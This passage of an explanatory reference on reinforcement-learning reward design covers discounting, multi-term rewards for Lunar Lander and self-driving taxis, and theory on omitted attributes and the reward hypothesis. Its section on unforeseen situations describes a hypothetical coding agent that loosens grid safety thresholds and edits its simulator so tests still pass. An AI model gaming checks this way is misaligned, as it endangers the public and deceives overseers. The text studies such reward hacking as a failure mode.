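# Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning When No Single Variable Defines Success

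## What is a reward function, and when does no single quantity define success?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated spacecraft, or a city street. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. A person writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces the reward.

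In some tasks, such as chess, the reward rule is obvious. The program should win, and the rules of the game define winning. In others, such as driving, running a power plant, and most office work, success has many parts that conflict, and somebody has to decide how to combine them before training can begin.

### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes its situation, such as the positions of nearby cars, and picks an action according to its policy, the rule (today usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions. The environment changes in response, and the reward function gives a number for that step. From time to time, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's numerical settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This loop often repeats for millions of steps.

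A trajectory is one complete record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took, such as a full game of Go or one taxi trip. The sum of the rewards over a trajectory is its return. Chance plays a part in most environments. A taxi following the same policy may meet a traffic jam one day and an empty road the next, so training aims for the highest average return over many trajectories.

Designers often make later rewards count for less. They pick a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay. The return G is then

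G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give a reward function simple enough to work through by hand. An agent moves across a grid of squares and gets +10 for stepping onto the goal square and −1 for stepping onto any other. Suppose it reaches the goal on its third step, and γ is 0.9:

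G = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2

Without discounting, the return would be 8. An agent that took one extra step would get a return of only 4.58, because it receives another penalty and the prize is discounted to 7.29.

Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent that decides ten times a second with γ at 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds. A twenty-minute drive would take 12,000 decisions, so a reward for arriving would be worth practically nothing at the start.

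The discount factor γ is therefore as much a part of the task's design as the rewards are. Driving researchers mostly discount because it helps their algorithms learn. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds up the rewards without discounting when it compares whole drives.

### What the agent maximises and what the designer wants

The return is the quantity that training is meant to maximise, and the task metric is the measure by which the designer judges the finished behaviour. The two often differ. Someone building a delivery robot may judge it by undamaged parcels delivered per day but train it on the distance to the next door, because that distance is available at every step. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving studies whose rewards contained hints about how to drive. Only three of the teams had reported the return, and most compared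 their policies by other measures. Without the return, it is hard to tell whether a car crashes often because the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or because the reward penalised crashes too little.

Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A sparse reward comes rarely, perhaps only at the end of a trajectory, while a dense reward comes at most steps. Sparse rewards tend to be easier to specify correctly, since the designer only has to recognise the finished result. But they are harder to learn from, because an agent that gets zero for nearly everything it tries gets no information about whether it is improving. A dense reward provides that information, but the designer then has to decide what counts as progress at each step. Mistakes in that decision can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

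### Go: the result is the goal

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned three board games by playing against itself. It has a simple reward, given only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The draw value is not used in Go.

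That is a very sparse reward for a game of a couple of hundred moves, so AlphaZero learns to predict it. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the final result. After each game against itself, training shifts those estimates towards the actual result. The program uses them to search for good moves in later games, so the final result comes to influence every move. The method needs a huge supply of finished games, which DeepMind produced on 5,000 specialised chips. Within 24 hours AlphaZero played all three games at a superhuman level, and it beat an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 games to 40.

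Nobody at DeepMind had to decide what good Go is. The rules settle who won, so the reward and the task metric coincide.

It is easy to lose that advantage. The winner in Go is the player with more points, so the margin of victory seems to give the same information as the result, in more detail. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested the idea by training a program to maximise its points margin on a small 9×9 board. They still judged it by wins, so the reward differed slightly from the task metric. A new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them.

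Training stalled after 1.4 million games, at a level below that of SAI, a similar program that learned from wins and losses. The best version won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3500. It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. Several times, in a balanced position, it tried for a bigger margin when it could have won narrowly, and lost the game. Pasqualini and colleagues think the reward may explain this, though fifteen games against one person are weak evidence about its style. The lower playing strength is better established, and part of it may come from instability, because a single point can change the winner, which makes the margin hard to learn from.

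Even in Go, some program designers want more than a win. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses the usual win-or-lose reward and adds an optional part that encourages active play, because earlier programs had sometimes played too passively. A designer who includes this part has to weigh playing style as well as winning.

### Lunar Lander: eight terms and one designer

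Lunar Lander is a small simulation that students and researchers use to test learning algorithms. The agent fires a spacecraft's engines and tries to land it gently on a pad. The source code, *lunar_lander.py*, contains the whole reward function, which has eight terms.

| What the term measures | Points |
|---|---|
| Distance from the pad | 100 × the reduction since the last step |
| Speed | 100 × the reduction since the last step |
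| Tilt | 100 × the reduction since the last step |
| Left leg | +10 on touching the ground, −10 on losing contact |
| Right leg | +10 on touching the ground, −10 on losing contact |
| Main engine | −0.3 for each step at full power |
| Side engines | −0.03 for each step at full power |
| Ending | +100 for coming to rest, −100 for crashing or leaving the view |

Most of this reward is dense. If the craft gets 0.01 units closer to the pad in one step, slows by 0.02 and has its main engine on, the agent receives 1 + 2 − 0.3 = 2.7 points. Those 100 points at the end are sparse reward, and they replace the last step's reward, according to *Lunar Lander* in the documentation for Gymnasium, the software library that maintains the simulation. A return of 200 counts as a solution, so the return is also the task metric.

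The weights reflect the designer's judgements. At 50 steps per simulated second, firing the main engine for just under seven seconds deducts as many points as the landing bonus adds. The craft earns that bonus whether it comes to rest on or off the pad. Only the distance term ties the reward to the pad, and a landing halfway between the pad and the edge of the screen loses roughly 50 points. Whether that is the right penalty hardly matters in a simulation, because the designer's choice defines the task. The software also measures all these quantities exactly, including whether each leg is touching the ground.

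### Driving: people must first agree on what counts

No set of rules defines a score for driving on public roads. Knox and colleagues call driving a "multiattribute problem", where an attribute is one outcome that matters to success. Their list of attributes includes progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents all have a stake in the result, but they weigh the attributes differently, and the right balance may change from one region to the next.

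What counts as success also depends on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts parking, where the car's final position and heading matter most, with racing, where lap time does, and with city driving, where the car must finish its route, obey traffic rules and interact safely with other road users. The survey recommends defining task completion before choosing any rewards. Even for the same car on the same street, success can depend on what the passenger wants. The system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has separate reward functions for when a passenger asks to go fast, ride comfortably or stop.

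Leaving an attribute out of a reward function is also a decision. Knox and colleagues point out that if the reward counts progress but ignores the passenger, the car may learn to accelerate and lurch in ways that make the ride miserable. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a study of simulated driving, includes two policies with the same network design and training algorithm but very different rewards. One reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with a collision coefficient of 0.5. The other raises that coefficient to 3 and adds terms for comfort (with a coefficient of 0.05), lane position, reversing and more.

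### Three taxi drives

Suppose a self-driving taxi can take a passenger across town in three ways. All three are legal, end at the right door and involve no collision, but they differ in travel time and in how often the car brakes hard.

| Drive | Minutes | Hard brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 6 |
| Middle | 26 | 3 |
| Slow | 30 | 0 |

None of the three drives in the table is both quicker and smoother than another. The fast drive takes six minutes less than the middle one but has three more hard brakes. The middle drive takes four minutes less than the slow one, also with three more hard brakes. A fourth drive of 28 minutes with four hard brakes would be easy to reject, because the middle drive is both quicker and smoother. But a passenger late for a train and a passenger with a sleeping baby could agree on all the figures for the original three and still choose differently.

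The two columns also hold different kinds of measurement. Travel time is an attribute the taxi can measure directly. Passenger comfort is also an attribute, but no sensor measures it, so the designer counts hard brakes instead. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the designer cares about. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise lists braking penalties under comfort in its table of reward terms.

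Hard braking can also stand in for danger. A stretch of road may go a long time without a crash, but hard braking is frequent enough to count. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) describes a Google study that compared braking data from Android Auto, Google's in-car software, with crash records and found significantly higher crash risk on roads with more hard braking. The full paper, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), proposes the measure as an early indicator for road safety. This evidence is about roads, however, and a proxy that ranks roads well may rank drives less well. Six hard brakes could mean that the taxi followed other cars too closely, or that it correctly stopped six times for pedestrians who stepped into the street.

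To train the taxi, the designer has to turn the table's columns into reward. A reward term is one component of the reward function, usually a measurement multiplied by a weight. Here one term could take away 1 point for each minute that passes and another could take away *w* points for each hard brake. Combining several terms into a single number is called scalarisation, and the commonest way to do it is a weighted sum:

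return = −(minutes) − *w* × (hard brakes)

The fast drive, without discounting, then has a return of −20 − 6*w*. Software can also keep the quantities separate. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the moon-landing simulation, reports four numbers at each time step: one for the landing or crash, one for the distance, speed, tilt and leg terms together, and one for the fuel of each type of engine. A standard learning algorithm, however, needs a single number to maximise. For the taxi, that means choosing *w*, which determines which drive scores highest. Further measurements of minutes and braking cannot determine its value.

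## Why are rewards harder to specify in more complex environments?

In 2014 the AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed the reward engineering principle. He argued that designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous. An agent that can do more things has more ways of earning reward, and the designer needs the reward to be right for all of them.

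In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano borrowed Dewey's term for a more exact problem. Suppose somebody scores each of an agent's attempts between 0 and 1, and can consult an adviser who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. The problem is to find a scoring method that makes good decisions the agent's best strategy. Even the adviser's help may not be enough. An agent that has to draw an original picture could copy a single existing one and change a few details, but the adviser might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to detect the copying. The adviser also may not know how the agent produced the picture, so Christiano suggested letting the adviser see that process. He thought the problem was tractable, and that people were unlikely to train reliably beneficial agents without solving it.

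Many researchers never have to design a reward function. Most studies report results on established benchmarks, which already include one (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The difficulty appears when someone builds an agent for a real task.

Knox and colleagues describe four challenges of designing a reward for driving. Success has many attributes, the people affected weigh them differently, nobody has a rigorous way to compare two candidate rewards, and much of the feedback comes at the end of the drive. The same challenges apply to many other tasks, especially physical ones. Recent theoretical work focuses on another difficulty, which is that capable agents reach situations the designer never imagined.

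### More attributes and more weights

Each extra attribute is one more thing to identify, measure and weigh, and the work of choosing weights grows fastest.

The reward in Lunar Lander has eight terms, each with its own weight. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can fix one weight and adjust the other seven. Trying five values for each of the seven gives 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Each needs its own training run, because the designer can't tell from the weights alone what an agent will learn. At an hour per run, testing them all would take nearly nine years of computing, and a ninth term would raise that to about 45 years. Designers therefore leave most of the combinations untried.

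The weights also affect whether the agent learns the task at all. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained simulated robots on four manipulation tasks, such as picking up a cube, and added reward terms for smooth movement and low effort. When those terms were present from the start at a weight of 0.25, the robots succeeded 62.1% of the time. When the robots learned the task first and the terms were added afterwards, with the same final weight, success rose to 97.6%. Freitag and colleagues think that penalties on movement discourage the exploration an agent needs. So when a set of weights produces a bad policy, the designer can't be sure whether the weights express the wrong trade-off or only interfered with learning.

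Some attributes can't go into the reward because nobody can measure them. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and argues that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools. Quality depends on how the tools work in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of quality that evaluations cover falls towards zero. But the proof assumes that what matters grows this quickly, and many pairs of tools may never interact in a way that matters.

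### No agreed way to compare two rewards

Even with a complete list of attributes, the people affected would disagree about the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions, one for each combination of interests and region. Alternatively, a single reward function could account for the context if the car could observe it.

Either way, somebody has to judge whether a proposed reward is good. Of the three taxi drives in the previous section, the fast one has the highest return if each hard brake deducts 1 point, but the slow one does if it deducts 2. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward matches stakeholders' interests, and no formal account of what designers do in practice. By their informal account, designers train some policies, look at how they behave, and consider which part of the reward might have caused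 any behavior they dislike. The process varies a lot between designers.

### Feedback that comes long after the action

When a car is rewarded only for arriving, it is hard to tell which of the drive's thousands of decisions mattered. Designers may therefore add hints about good driving to the reward, as in 13 of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed. These hints can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

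*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds that rewarding an intermediate step as if it were the goal is risky when the agent can reach the real goal only occasionally but can stay at the intermediate step indefinitely. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and needs 100 time steps for each round trip. Its designer adds 0.2 points for every time step at a customer's door, because the robot is usually there just before a delivery. A robot that stands at the door for 100 time steps earns 20 points without delivering anything. The paper proves this result only for one small constructed environment, but predicts the same problem in more complex ones.

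### Situations the designer never imagined

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Then it modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who had thought of this could have ruled it out, but there are too many such possibilities for anyone to list them all in advance.

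Testing the agent's values has a similar limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and therefore four possible settings. People assign a value of 0.9 to the setting in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two in which only one train turns, and 0 to the one in which both turn and crash. An agent could agree with people about the first three settings but value the crash at 1. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass this agent, which would then choose the crash. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and one wrong value among them is enough to cause the same kind of failure.

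Cross and colleagues also prove that when the settings vary continuously, a test that tolerates any error at all will let some catastrophic agents through. They show only that such agents exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The agent in their proof has nearly normal values except for a sharp spike at the worst possible outcome, and they concede this is not very natural.

Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much information a designer would have to supply in advance to make a reward safe for a highly capable agent. The minimum grows with the product

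(bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome) × 1/*p*

where *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. A low *p* means that the outcome the designer had in mind will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to supply many alternatives. For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. Marklund and colleagues guess that specifying one could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

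The result depends heavily on those guesses. If one outcome in a thousand were acceptable, about ten bits would identify one, and a million alternatives would need about ten million bits, or little more than a megabyte. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but still none between groups. Reward models trained on human judgements presumably fall in between, a case the theory doesn't yet cover.

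### When the reward omits an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021) studied what happens when a designer leaves something a person cares about out of the reward. In their model, the person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The reward covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers, and the agent increases the reward as far as resources allow.

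If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little of an omitted attribute, spend the freed resources on one in the reward, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

For example, let the true value of a situation be √a + √b + √c, where the three attributes share 12 units of a resource:

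a + b + c = 12

Square roots give diminishing returns, so the best division is (4, 4, 4), worth 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An agent with the reward √a + √b gains nothing from c, so it chooses (6, 6, 0), worth about 4.9.

If we replace the square roots with natural logarithms, (4, 4, 4) is worth about 4.2. As the agent moves the last of the resource out of c, the value falls to −1.0 when c is 0.01, to −5.6 when c is 0.0001, and without limit as c approaches 0. Square roots suit an attribute that people can do without, with some loss, such as music in the taxi, while logarithms suit one that they cannot do without, such as breathable air.

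Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition under which rewards that omit an attribute lead to unlimited loss. For any level of value, however low, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or take the world's value below that level. Every reward that omits an attribute then eventually drives value below that level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designer includes and however the agent optimises. Diminishing returns and rising costs, with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the condition.

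They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises for a while and then falls below its starting level. Every other pair of attributes gives the same result.

Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a lower limit on the omitted attribute can prevent the harm altogether. In the square-root example, c cannot go below zero, so whether the agent makes things worse depends on where it starts. Moving to (6, 6, 0) is a loss from (3, 3, 3), which is worth 5.2, but an improvement from (2, 2, 2), which is worth 4.2.

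Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any measure of value with a lower bound, although a bad proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His simpler condition is that an omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible situation with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The starting point (3, 3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2, 2) does not. Like the original theorem, Neth's version concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

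Including every attribute doesn't solve the problem if the weights are wrong. With the reward √a + √b + 0.1√c, the agent spends only about 0.06 units on c, and the result is worth 5.1. Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent whose reward rises with every attribute will at least reach the Pareto front, the set of options from which no attribute can improve without loss on another. But for every point on the front, including the one people like least, there is a reward of this kind that leads the agent there. A restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

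### Remedies and their conditions

One remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to make the agent leave the attributes omitted from its reward unchanged. If an agent with the reward √a + √b starts at (2, 2, 4) and cannot change c, it moves to (4, 4, 4), the best division. But in practice, the agent would have to protect a large number of things that nobody has told it about.

Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. At regular intervals, a person works out which attributes would add the most value per unit of resource and rewards those. At (9, 2, 1), another unit of b or c is worth more than another unit of a, so the reward should cover b and c. This guarantees improvement as long as the most valuable attributes differ enough from the rest, but only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the agent might waste resources, switching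 it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, under the assumptions of both.

Neth doubts that anyone could apply this. A person who could measure every attribute and its marginal value would hardly need a proxy. He more modestly suggests pursuing a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This still requires someone to notice the decline, which may begin with the first step.

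Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting how hard the agent optimises, either by keeping its policy close to a safe starting policy or by ending training early. They prove that even with very little information about what people want, some combination of reward and limit does better on average than a policy chosen with no information. Because the limit also restricts how much good the agent can do, they want more research on agents that keep learning what people want while they work.

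## Can one number express a goal with many parts?

The remedies in the previous section mostly assume that some reward function would express what people want and that the designer only has to find it. Researchers disagree about whether such a function always exists. A taxi's reward has to put minutes, hard brakes and everything else that matters on one scale, and some goals may not fit on one scale.

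### Two hypotheses about reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes his claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum (the average over chance) of a single number that the agent receives. If Sutton is right, every goal a taxi company could have corresponds to some reward function.

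Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes the different claim that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. An artificial agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, build tools, and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues expect that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities.

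The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while *Reward is enough* is about what an agent learns by pursuing any such goal. Either could be true without the other, since collecting pebbles might produce a very intelligent agent even if no reward could express justice. The reward hypothesis matters more to a designer, because a taxi company can't use an agent that only collects pebbles, however intelligent it is.

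### Four axioms from economics

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a fast drive and a 10% chance of a slow one. They also assume that a preference for one policy over another comes from the histories the policies produce.

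Four of their five axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s.

Completeness means the company can compare any two gambles. It may be indifferent between a 20-minute drive with six hard brakes and a 30-minute drive with none, but it can't refuse to compare them.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If the company prefers the slow drive to the middle one and the middle one to the fast one, it must prefer the slow drive to the fast one.

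Independence means that adding the same alternative to both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side you prefer. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives you an apple on heads, another gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. Under independence, you must prefer the first coin, however heavily both coins are weighted towards tails.

Continuity requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to you as the banana. This is a demanding requirement. A company that prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to crashing, must accept some chance of a crash, perhaps a tiny one, to avoid being late.

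Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when you can assign each history a number so that the preferred gamble always has the higher average. So if the axioms hold, one number can express a goal however many parts it has, and that number doesn't have to be a weighted sum of scores for the parts.

These numbers are easy to turn into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in the number since the previous step. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which no real agent or designer can fully remember. Standard learning algorithms instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

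### A fifth axiom, about time

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step before two different histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ, which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step.

Suppose that a smooth ride is worth 10 to a passenger, a rough ride 4, and a minute's wait −1. If γ is 1 for the wait, the passenger must be indifferent between two coin tosses:

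- heads, wait and then have the smooth ride; tails, have the rough ride at once
- heads, wait and then have the rough ride; tails, have the smooth ride at once

Each toss gives an even chance of either ride and an even chance of a wait, and is worth 6.5 on average. If γ is 0.9, the wait shrinks the gap between the two rides from 6 to 5.4. But a passenger who normally prefers the smooth ride but prefers the rough one after a wait violates the axiom whatever γ is, because multiplying the gap by a positive number or zero can't reverse the preference.

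Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* and a discount factor γ for each step such that

value of (a step, then the rest) = *r*(step) + γ(step) × value of the rest

and the preferred gamble always has the higher average value. This is the return from the first section of this reference, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. The reward is unique, apart from multiplication by a positive constant. To prove that it exists, they define the reward for a step as the value of a history containing only that step, and then apply the fifth axiom to any history and the empty one, which is worth zero. The revised paper comes with a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

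The preferences determine the discount factor as well as the reward. The theorem also covers the preferences of a designer who can observe things the agent can't, as long as the designer supplies the reward.

### Two tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A year before this theorem, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identified tasks that no Markov reward can express, such as continuing to move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. The paper explains the problem using an abstract example with two states and two actions. In a concrete version, a cleaning robot passes through two rooms and can vacuum or mop in each. Its owner wants it to do each job once, in either order.

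Let v₁ and m₁ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping in room 1, and v₂ and m₂ the rewards in room 2. If both acceptable plans earn the highest possible return, B, then

v₁ + m₂ = B and m₁ + v₂ = B

Adding these together gives

(v₁ + v₂) + (m₁ + m₂) = 2B

So the average of what vacuuming twice and mopping twice earn is B. Neither can earn more than B, so each earns exactly B. Any reward that makes the two acceptable plans the best therefore makes the two unacceptable plans equally good.

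Bowling and colleagues reply that the owner's preferences violate the fifth axiom. If the robot vacuumed in room 1, the owner wants it to mop next, and if it mopped, the owner wants it to vacuum, so the earlier step reverses the preference. Memory solves the problem, because a Markov reward can give the robot a point for switching if its observations include the job it did in room 1.

Abel and colleagues' other example depends on what a robot would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen and stays there. Its designer finds this acceptable only if the robot would turn back on reaching the cellar. A robot that would turn back and one that wouldn't both stay in the kitchen, so they produce the same history and every reward gives them the same return.

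Bowling and colleagues exclude this example through an assumption separate from the axioms, that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce. A designer could reasonably object to excluding it by definition, because what the robot would do in the cellar matters a great deal if somebody later carries it there.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, which mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some sets had no reward that made exactly those policies the best. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and didn't also have to tie with each other. Fewer did when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. But random sets of policies are not much like human goals, so we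 can't tell from these results how often a real task would have no suitable reward.

### Maximising one quantity while limiting another

Engineers often set goals that include limits, such as producing as much power as possible while keeping average emissions below a legal maximum. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate independence. Their example is abstract, but taxi drives can illustrate the same point. Suppose a fast drive scores 1 for speed and −1 for comfort, and a gentle drive scores 0 for speed and 1 for comfort. The company wants the highest average speed score with an average comfort score of at least 0.

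| Plan | Average speed | Average comfort | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half fast drives, half gentle | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: all fast drives | 1 | −1 | No |
| Plan A half the time, otherwise gentle drives | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Plan B half the time, otherwise gentle drives | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The company prefers plan A to plan B because B exceeds the limit. But when it mixes each plan equally with gentle drives, both mixtures are within the limit and the one containing B is faster, so the company prefers that one. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

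This goal also violates continuity. The company prefers plan A to gentle drives alone, and gentle drives alone to plan B, so continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as gentle drives alone. No such mixture exists, because adding even a little of plan B to plan A takes average comfort below 0, which makes the mixture worse than gentle drives alone.

A weighted sum can't replace the limit here. If the reward is speed + *w* × comfort, a fast drive earns 1 − *w* and a gentle drive earns *w*. Fast drives alone are best when *w* is below 0.5, and gentle drives alone are best when it is above. At 0.5 every mixture is equally good, so no weight makes plan A the only best plan. The difficulty arises because the limit applies to an average. If the company required every drive to score at least 0 for comfort, a large penalty on fast drives would be enough. Some algorithms enforce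 limits on averages separately from the reward.

### What weighted sums leave out

A reward can make the right policy the best and still rank all the others wrongly. This matters in complex environments, where training rarely finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore require a reward to rank every policy in the same order as the goal. If a reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward would work for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They prove that no Markov reward meets the stricter requirement for most goals of three kinds.

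The first kind of goal has several objectives, and a Markov reward can express it only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes putting safety strictly before speed, raising whichever objective scores lowest, meeting as many targets as possible, and maximising one quantity once another has reached a threshold. This theorem does not determine the weights, and neither does a similar one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining several people's preferences into those of a group.

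The three taxi drives from the first section show how restrictive a weighted sum can be. They took 20, 26 and 30 minutes, with six, three and zero hard brakes. If the return is −(minutes) − *w* × (hard brakes), the middle drive beats the fast one only when *w* is above 2, and beats the slow one only when *w* is below 1⅓. No weight meets both conditions, so the middle drive never scores best, although a passenger might well prefer it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues. Some of the best available compromises lie where the Pareto front curves inwards, and no set of weights will select them.

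A different formula can select the middle drive. If the designer subtracts 0.3 times the square of the number of hard brakes, the fast drive scores −30.8, the middle one −28.7 and the slow one −30. But the first hard brake then deducts 0.3 points and the sixth deducts 3.3, so the reward depends on how often the car has already braked hard. A single number can still express this preference, as long as the taxi's observations include the number of hard brakes so far.

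The second kind of goal involves caution about risk. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain option is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble √11 / 2 ≈ 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce a return that follows such a curve of the original return for all possible trajectories.

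*Reward is enough*, by contrast, lists risk-averse goals among those a reward can represent. The two papers are compatible if the agent can keep a running total. Without discounting, the designer can then reward each step with the increase in the square root of the total, and these increases add up to the square root of the final total. An ordinary Markov reward can't do this, because the same action would have to earn less later in the trajectory.

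The third kind of goal, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what an agent could do. For example, a robot should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In a known building, the designer can list the places with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. But no single Markov reward expresses this goal in every building. Skalse and Abate think that compiling such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unfamiliar environments. They also see a practical use for modal goals, because a robot that has learned in simulation to avoid merely risky places may be safer in the real world, where the risks could be greater.

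*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 workshop paper, concludes from the same three kinds of task that the hypothesis is wrong, but each kind conflicts with it for a different reason. Caution about risk, represented by a utility curve, satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and violates only the additional axiom about time, so adding memory fixes the problem. Modal goals depend on the environment, so they fall outside Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, which doesn't refer to the environment. Only goals with several objectives conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, usually independence or continuity. Whether these goals refute the reward hypothesis depends on whether a coherent goal can violate those axioms.

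### Must a coherent goal satisfy the axioms?

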